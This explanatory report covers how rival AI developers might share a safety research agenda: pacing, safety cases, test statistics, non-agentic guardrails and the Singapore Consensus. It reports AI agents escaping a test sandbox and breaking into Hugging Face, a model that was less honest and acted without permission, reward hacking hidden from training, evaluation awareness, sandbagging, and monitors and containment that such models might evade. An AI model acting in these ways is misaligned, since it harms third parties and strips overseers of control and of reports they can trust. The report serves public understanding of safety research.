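# What rival AI developers would need for a shared research agenda on safely building more capable systems

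## What does it mean for rival developers to seek a common scientific path?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. Yet many of their leaders and scientists publicly warned that year that nobody yet knows how to keep much stronger systems safe, and several proposed that rivals work on the problem together. To do so, they would need a shared research agenda, which is a set of questions, methods and milestones that several institutions accept and divide among themselves.

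OpenAI and Anthropic are in a close race. In November 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of capability and trailed it by three points on another, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Anthropic went public that month, and its stock rose 17% in one day, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Governments add to the competitive pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. A company that slows down alone risks letting its competitors move ahead, as Harsh Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Slowing down alone may not make the world safer either, since competitors would still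 release their models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the basic terms

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger pre-release model, with reduced refusals, on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the AI agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because it might hold solutions to the test. The economic damage was minimal, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

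This case illustrates several terms used in the debate. *Capability* is what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what its developer allows; here, the agents could break into real computer systems. An *evaluation*, such as ExploitGym, is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and also the research towards that goal. The agents' alignment was patchy. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that they kept to a rule against tricking people into giving them access but ignored the spirit of other values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's systems or examines its safety work, as the research organisation METR did when it later investigated the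 agents' conduct.

Other terms name ways of finding out what a model is doing. *Interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by training a monitor to read the activity inside the network. The *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, which may let a person catch it planning to cheat on a test. *Scalable oversight* methods help people judge work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people will have to supervise systems that surpass them. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built an agent out of Claude to study this technique (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

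A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use or stage of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that the company now writes one before large training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly. *Dual-use research* is research that can serve safety but can also raise capability or help misuse. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It advanced alignment and was also key to making the first AI assistants, the products over which the companies now compete.

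### Questions, standards and speed

Rivals can agree on research questions, safety standards or the speed of development. People often conflate these in public debate, but a company could accept any one and refuse the others.

Rival developers can most easily agree on which questions to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out a common list. It was published in July 2026 by Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and does or funds research on its risks. The topics under risk assessment include system evaluations, the risk of losing control of an AI, and secure infrastructure for testing. Endorsing the list does not bind a company to anything, so each company can still decide how many people to assign to these topics and what to release in the meantime.

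A safety standard is a rule about what a developer must do or demonstrate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to set common standards for the most powerful systems while continuing to compete commercially. They complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun work on a standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A standard does not necessarily slow developers down if they can meet it quickly.

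Agreement on speed is called *pacing*, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, including the option to slow it. People who endorse pacing mean different things by it. Amodei wants companies to take the time to align and safeguard their models before capability rises further. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk, who backed Amodei's call, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from release. The difference matters because delaying release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. They did so during an internal test, and one of the models was not yet on sale.

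Research is the least binding of the three to agree on, but the other two depend on it. Altman and Brockman propose that the criteria for passing a first capability threshold focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can observe what a model is doing. Before anyone can write that rule, researchers have to work out how to measure monitorability and how much of it is enough. A speed limit that lifts once developers meet the rule depends on the same research.

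### Four degrees of sharing

The least a developer can do toward a common path is publish its results, which it can do alone while choosing what to leave out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a strategy based on this, a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques and copy its responsible practices because good researchers prefer to work where those exist. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice, though this is his account of his own company's influence. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws others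 into the race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) along with the race for good practice, which is a poor trade if the best current practice falls well short of what is needed.

A second degree is to adopt the same research questions, as with the Singapore list. Companies can then divide the work and notice what nobody is studying. They disclose little by sharing questions, far less than they would by sharing methods.

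Companies can compare their results if they share methods and data, but secrecy makes this harder. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), log-perplexity is −(1/N) × Σ log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. He reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce striking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last of these models.

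But OpenAI measured those figures on its internal codebase, which its rivals do not have. Pachocki concedes that developers test on different data and train on different mixtures, so their numbers are not comparable, and that the measure misses the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. He hopes openness will lead to comparisons that transfer from one company to another. For now, OpenAI has published a result about itself, which is useful but is the lowest degree of sharing.

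Joint projects are the furthest-reaching form of cooperation, with staff from several companies running the same experiments, perhaps on each other's systems. Pachocki's essay also points toward this kind of work. He asks developers to work out together how to test the next generation of models and how to probe the safety cases for them by the time anyone first uses them. If outsiders did this testing on models still in development, a developer would have to show competitors something it has not yet sold.

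### How the demand arose in 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic had already argued that the world should have the option to slow frontier development for a time if AI began to speed up its own progress markedly, as Shivam notes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published an essay on AI policy that month, SiliconANGLE reported. In late July, employees of rival companies jointly issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that has gathered 1,386 signatures. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" required "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then rise faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that each company and each country is under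 pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found the consensus striking because, as he told Fortune (2026), "there are many bitter rivalries and disagreements in the industry." OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the text as companies, Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He attributed the wide support partly to the wording, since a person can sign a request to prepare the means of slowing down without thinking that the time to slow down has come.

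The signatories' comments show how limited their agreement is. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps people see that coordination may become necessary. He would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The Decoder picked out two signatories with more serious doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. The 1,386 signatures are therefore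 good evidence that people who see the systems up close are worried, but weak evidence that they support any particular remedy.

Pachocki gave the worry a technical basis on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. He argues that developers make these systems by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power, and get something whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Training can reward good conduct in the situations it covers, but what matters is how a model acts in situations unlike those, and researchers have no satisfactory theory of that. OpenAI therefore relies on checking its models, mainly by reading their chain of thought. The company tries to reward only the outcome of the reasoning and leave the reasoning itself alone, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

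Pachocki reports that this check is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, much of which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until developers share safety requirements. But he thinks the best reason to train smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI. He also says that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

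Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed within a week. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The two differ somewhat on the law, since Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support, while Altman sees no reason to wait for an antitrust exemption.

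The most important passage in Amodei's essay for a research agenda is about when a slowdown would be useful. He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used one. The models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models do go wrong in instructive ways, so an extra year or two would now be very valuable if researchers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability, testing and better day-to-day operations among the other uses he has in mind. His argument implies that a slowdown would achieve very little without a research programme.

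Of these authors, Pachocki perhaps comes closest to speaking of a common scientific path. In his November essay, he hopes that OpenAI's figures will be a step towards "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts".

### The sceptics

Many observers think that the companies warn of AI's dangers out of self-interest. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei made his proposal while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, an objection that stands even if Amodei is sincere. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards the risk of an AI takeover as overblown and names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. The same report says others suspect that talk of doom will produce rules that favour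 the largest companies over smaller competitors. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, described the companies as jumping on a "hype train".

The most damaging evidence for this view comes from lobbying. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that New York legislator Alex Bores told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. Some acts that cost money are evidence against this view. OpenAI's September pause is one, though the company itself is the source for its cost. Sharing the perplexity figures is another, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that METR confirmed the cost to OpenAI. Motive settles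 only part of the question, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who profits from talking about it.

Others see no need for a slowdown or think one is impossible. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern in Anthropic's claims that AI is starting to build itself, and that progress might or might not speed up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

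If Giansiracusa is right, the whole effort is not urgent. Bessent's doubt is only about speed. American companies could share test methods or divide up research questions without giving a Chinese competitor a lead, provided that what they share does not itself make models more capable, which is hard to guarantee with dual-use research.

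## What would researchers have to show before a more capable system is built?

A shared research agenda needs to specify what evidence would justify training a stronger model. Frontier developers have borrowed a method for this, the safety case, from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the inspector, so the operator has to argue that the plant is safe before running it.

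Developers can make the argument for a system's safety before the system is finished. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and development includes designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards. "Safe enough" means that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers can't settle that by taking more measurements.

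### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Six weeks earlier, it was holding back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

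A safety case starts with a claim. "This model is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what would refute it. A usable claim names the system, the setting, the harm and the level of risk. For example, a developer might claim that another month of a given run has less than a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm outside the company's computers. (The figure is only an illustration.)

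The argument then breaks the claim into smaller ones that people can check. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI wants the documentation to cover three layers of protection. Alignment training should make the model unlikely to attempt anything harmful. If it does attempt something, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) should contain it. Live monitoring should catch whatever the sandbox lets through.

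The strength of this argument depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of the three fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if the model is very capable, all three might fail for the same reason. The model could work out that its surroundings are poorly guarded, find the gap and disguise what it is doing. The combined risk could then be close to one in 100. A good safety case therefore needs an argument that the layers are independent, as well as that each one works.

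The evidence differs by layer. For alignment, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review the training data and fix any tasks that a model can win by cheating (reward hacking). For containment, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes repeated red-teaming, in which testers use intermediate versions of the model in training to attack OpenAI's defences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

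For monitoring, the guidelines call for high recall, which means catching a large share of misconduct. Researchers can measure recall only on kinds of misconduct they already know about. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. A model might therefore keep working for up to an hour after the first sign of a problem, and researchers would have to show in the safety case that it could not do serious damage in that time. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

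Finally, the case should identify its possible defeaters, which are reasons to stop accepting the argument. A defeater can contradict the claim directly, as when a model escapes, or undermine the evidence, as when researchers learn that the model knew it was taking a test. OpenAI's guidelines assign people to look for defeaters. According to 卜, a colleague looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff discover something that invalidates the case, such as a new security vulnerability, they must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

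OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release shows how evidence can defeat a claim, though the decision was about releasing a model rather than building a more capable one. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

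### What OpenAI leaves undefined

OpenAI describes safety cases as a "north star" that it is working towards, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that each model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release. It has explained much more about who reviews a case than about what would make one good enough. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models notice that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block a run, but The Indian Express gives no values for them. Without a number, each senior leader has to decide privately how much risk justifies a veto.

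The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's November essay on perplexity, Pachocki writes that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities by teaching it to predict huge amounts of data, and that later stages draw those abilities out. If he is right, a company that writes a safety case just before reinforcement learning has already created the abilities that worry people. The safety case can still prevent harm, because a model that has not learned to act on its abilities is easier to contain. But to decide whether to build a more capable system at all, researchers would need a safety case before pretraining. Developers can delay that stage too. Anthropic put off pretraining new advanced models for six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

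Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it carried out its whole list, but that even this would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that the method relies on listing risks, so it gives no protection against a risk that nobody thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because even when the sandbox blocks an escape, the attempt is evidence against trusting the model. If a developer records only successful escapes, its record could stay clean while the model becomes steadily less trustworthy and safety comes to depend entirely on containment.

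### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and people easily overestimate what a clean result means. Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of failing badly on any one run, and that researchers carry out n independent runs. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

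(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1% (the rule of three). At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that.

Researchers would need about three million clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day at the same level of use. A single failure among the original 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Which of these rates are tolerable depends on the harm. A thousand wrong answers about train times would be a nuisance, but that many attempts to break into other companies' computers would be a disaster, and even one failure is too many for the worst outcomes.

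The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose researchers get their 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario almost entirely determines how the model behaves. They then have only about 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. A large number of test runs is therefore uninformative unless the developer also reports how varied they were.

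### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only in situations like the ones tested. Suppose a model passes every test but always fails on a kind of request that the tests left out. If that kind makes up 1% of real requests, the model would fail 10,000 times a day when handling a million requests a day. Running the same tests more times would tighten the bound without revealing any of these failures.

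OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 with a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Employees who used it internally saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted than a short test can cover. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI takes the episode as support for iterative deployment, which means learning about a system by releasing it in stages. That approach is reasonable only for failures that developers can recover from.

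Evaluation awareness is a harder problem. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. This doesn't require an elaborate plan. If training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

The same arithmetic shows how much test recognition can weaken the evidence. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never fails on those. The failure rate in testing is then p(1 − r), where p is the failure rate when the model does not think it is being tested. After n clean runs, the upper bound on p is 3/[n(1 − r)]. If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, only about 300 provide evidence about p, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises 99%, the bound is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no upper bound on its failure rate in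 real use.

Researchers have to estimate r, which is also hard. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training, and current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. A related problem for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging as a subject for further research, outside the categories for which the company already had mature evaluations.

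In its guidelines, OpenAI partly addresses this by asking developers to track "metagaming", in which a model identifies a test and adjusts its behaviour. Researchers can also make tests more realistic or study the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Each method helps, but each depends on a further claim that needs its own evidence. A developer that relies on clean test results has to show either that the model could not tell the tests from real use or that it would have behaved the same way if it could.

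Developers can make a simpler argument for a weak model, that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. As capability rises, they can no longer make that argument and have to show that safeguards would stop the model or that it would not try. OpenAI's framework reflects this change by requiring adequate safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches its "High" capability level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical".

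### Improving present methods step by step

Most frontier developers hope to gather this evidence gradually. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an unusually explicit account of this strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Better oversight and training should produce a model that does what people intend, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if the training fails.

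They state the assumptions behind this. They expect developers to keep building AI with today's broad methods of learning and search, and they see no reason for capability to stop at the human level. They are uncertain when very capable systems will arrive, and they accept that AI may speed up its own development. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that a modest increase in computing power and research effort will not produce a large jump in capability. Much depends on this last assumption, because if each generation resembles the one before, researchers can learn from one generation's failures before they build the next.

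Pachocki's figures give some reason to doubt it. He reports that OpenAI could not predict which abilities, such as the recent ones in mathematics, would appear at which level of perplexity. He expects more new abilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, but The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Abilities that matter for safety can appear abruptly even when perplexity improves smoothly.

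Defenders of the gradual approach can reply that their assumption concerns inputs. If a large step brings surprises, a developer can take a smaller one and test more often. This is a good reply, but it commits them to slowing down when necessary. If automated research made progress ten times faster, changes that now take ten months would take one, and researchers would have to test ten times faster or delay training until they caught up. The gradual approach therefore depends on good rules for when to stop. Companies had written some rules of this kind by 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a Google DeepMind policy under which internal councils review a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. It also quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Both companies wrote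 their own rules and judged their own compliance.

### Building systems that do not act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks developers are building the wrong kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the danger comes largely from agency, the combination of intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it.

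Their design has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and assigns each a probability. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, so its answers are less certain when plausible theories conflict. A conventional agent receives rewards for getting results, and as it becomes more capable, it gets better at earning them in ways its designers did not intend. Bengio and his colleagues hope that giving their system more computing power would be safer, because its answers would move closer to the correct probabilities.

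The difficulty is that people want AI that does things. Companies sell agents that write software and run errands, and a company that offered only careful answers would probably lose customers to rivals. The separation between answering questions and acting may not last either, because anyone could turn a good question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a program that repeatedly queries it for the next step and then carries that step out.

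Bengio and his colleagues answer the first point by proposing Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate were too high. Companies could then keep selling agents, which weakens the commercial objection considerably, but a careless or malicious user could still build an agent without a guardrail.

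If a Scientist AI guardrail blocks actions to which it assigns more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, researchers would have to show that its estimates are accurate. That means checking them against outcomes, including for actions unlike any in its training data, and researchers cannot collect many examples of catastrophe. Scientist AI changes which system people have to trust. That may well be an improvement, but researchers would still have to judge the risk of rare events from limited tests.

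### Prohibition until scientists agree

A third group wants developers to hold off on building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The proposal would not stop all work on AI. Bengio signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning.

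Critics of this proposal can argue that it seems circular, because scientists cannot agree that superintelligence is safe without studying it, and they cannot study it if nobody may build it. The wording also leaves open questions such as how many scientists make a consensus and who counts them. A state or company that ignored the prohibition might gain a decisive lead.

Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by studying weaker systems and testing whether their methods for controlling one generation let them correctly predict how the next will behave. A long record of correct predictions would be real evidence that the methods work, while repeated surprises would be a good reason to keep the prohibition. Amodei's view that researchers can learn from the ways today's models go wrong supports this reply, although he proposes pacing development, not banning it. The worry about defectors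 is harder to answer, because alignment research would not stop a government determined to race.

OpenAI's leaders have moved partway towards this position. In OpenAI's November statement, Altman and Brockman propose evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. If so, a safety case for superintelligence has to show that people could still understand and correct the system, as well as that it is aligned. Altman and Brockman differ from the 2025 statement on who has to be convinced. The 2025 statement requires agreement among scientists and support from the public, while InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what part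 governments would play.

These approaches are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A developer could proceed gradually with today's models, add a non-agentic guardrail, and accept a prohibition on systems far beyond human ability. All three approaches would need some of the same preliminary research.

### Measures, thresholds and replication

Researchers would first need to agree on what to measure. Pachocki's candidate for capability is perplexity, which rivals cannot yet compare and which misses advances made outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. Mint's *Explained* quotes him conceding that perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and without knowing that floor researchers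 cannot tell how large an advance a given reduction represents. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of a model's avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about 17% if the floor is 0.30.

Developers can use a measure of capability to decide when they need new evidence of safety, but they need something else to judge that evidence. OpenAI's preferred candidate is monitorability. Developers would also need comparable ways to report evaluation awareness and the variety of their tests, since a failure rate means little without that information.

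They would then need thresholds for both capability and safety. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit on capability and to specify what they must achieve before passing it, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has set neither the limit nor a date. The threshold for safety is missing too. OpenAI hopes that international standards can define high-quality evidence and set baselines for the rigour of safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A useful standard would have to state a tolerable failure rate for each kind of harm, and how confident researchers must be that the true rate is lower. Altman and Brockman expect, surely rightly, that applying any standard will require some judgement. But if the company that wants to proceed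 makes that judgement, a vague threshold will not restrain it much.

Replication is the requirement furthest from being met. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the figures come from the company's internal code. A third-party evaluator could solve much of this problem by running every developer's models on a collection of new text. It would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. It would also need to report error per byte rather than per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects per-token scores.

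Safety results are harder to repeat. A rival might find that a monitor which catches 99% of misconduct in one company's model catches far less in its own, perhaps because the two models learned to reason in different ways. To find out, researchers would need access to the monitor, the test cases and a second frontier model. Without that access, outside researchers can't check the gradual approach's stopping rules or a guardrail's probabilities, and scientists have no shared results on which to base the consensus that the 2025 statement calls for.

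## Which research and investments do the joint agendas encourage?

Scientists from rival companies and countries have agreed on a list of research questions, though they have few shared results. The most detailed version is the *Singapore Consensus*. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew up the first edition around a conference on 26 April 2025, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second conference in May 2026. Both editions cover technical research on making general-purpose AI more trustworthy and leave out research on AI policy. Singapore organised the second conference to encourage companies and governments to invest enough for safety research to keep pace with capability.

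### The 2025 edition

An eight-member committee wrote the first draft. Its members drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on more than a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sent the draft to the conference participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds. Staff of those three companies and Meta took part, as did researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

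Song and colleagues divide the field into three domains, following the principle of defence in depth, which is that if one layer of protection fails, another may still hold. Risk assessment means working out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development means building a system that behaves as intended. Control means monitoring the system after deployment and stepping in when something goes wrong.

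Much of the work under risk assessment concerns whether tests measure what they claim to measure. For example, simple choices in experimental design can greatly change the results when researchers evaluate an AI's values. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. They want a science of measurement for AI, or metrology, that would address three kinds of validity. Internal validity means that a high score reflects real ability and not tricks of test-taking; external validity means that the result carries over to real use; and construct validity means that a score labelled "deception", for instance, measures deception.

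The joint agendas also recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. In a hypothetical study where 12% of novices succeeded with the model and 4% without it, the uplift would be eight percentage points. Such a study is better evidence of danger than a virology quiz, because a model can know a great deal and still be little help to a novice.

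Outside evaluators would need secure infrastructure for this work, ideally double-blind, so that the evaluator couldn't copy the model's parameters and the developer couldn't see which tests the evaluator was running. The remaining topics in this domain include forecasting AI's effects on society, assessing the risk of losing control of a system, and checking whether a company has procedures for getting bad news from its engineers to its leaders.

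Development begins with specifying what the system should do, which is hard even when it serves only one person. Song and colleagues describe a model that found weaknesses in how its developer scored its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them. OpenAI hopes to avoid this by leaving the chain of thought alone during training. Developers also struggle to define which requests are harmful, because a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. People also disagree about how AI should behave, so the researchers suggest borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, for instance by voting.

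Once developers have a specification, they have to build a system that meets it and then verify that it does. Research topics for building include curating training data, making models harder to tamper with, and making precise edits to finished models. Topics for verification include formal proof, robustness testing and interpretability.

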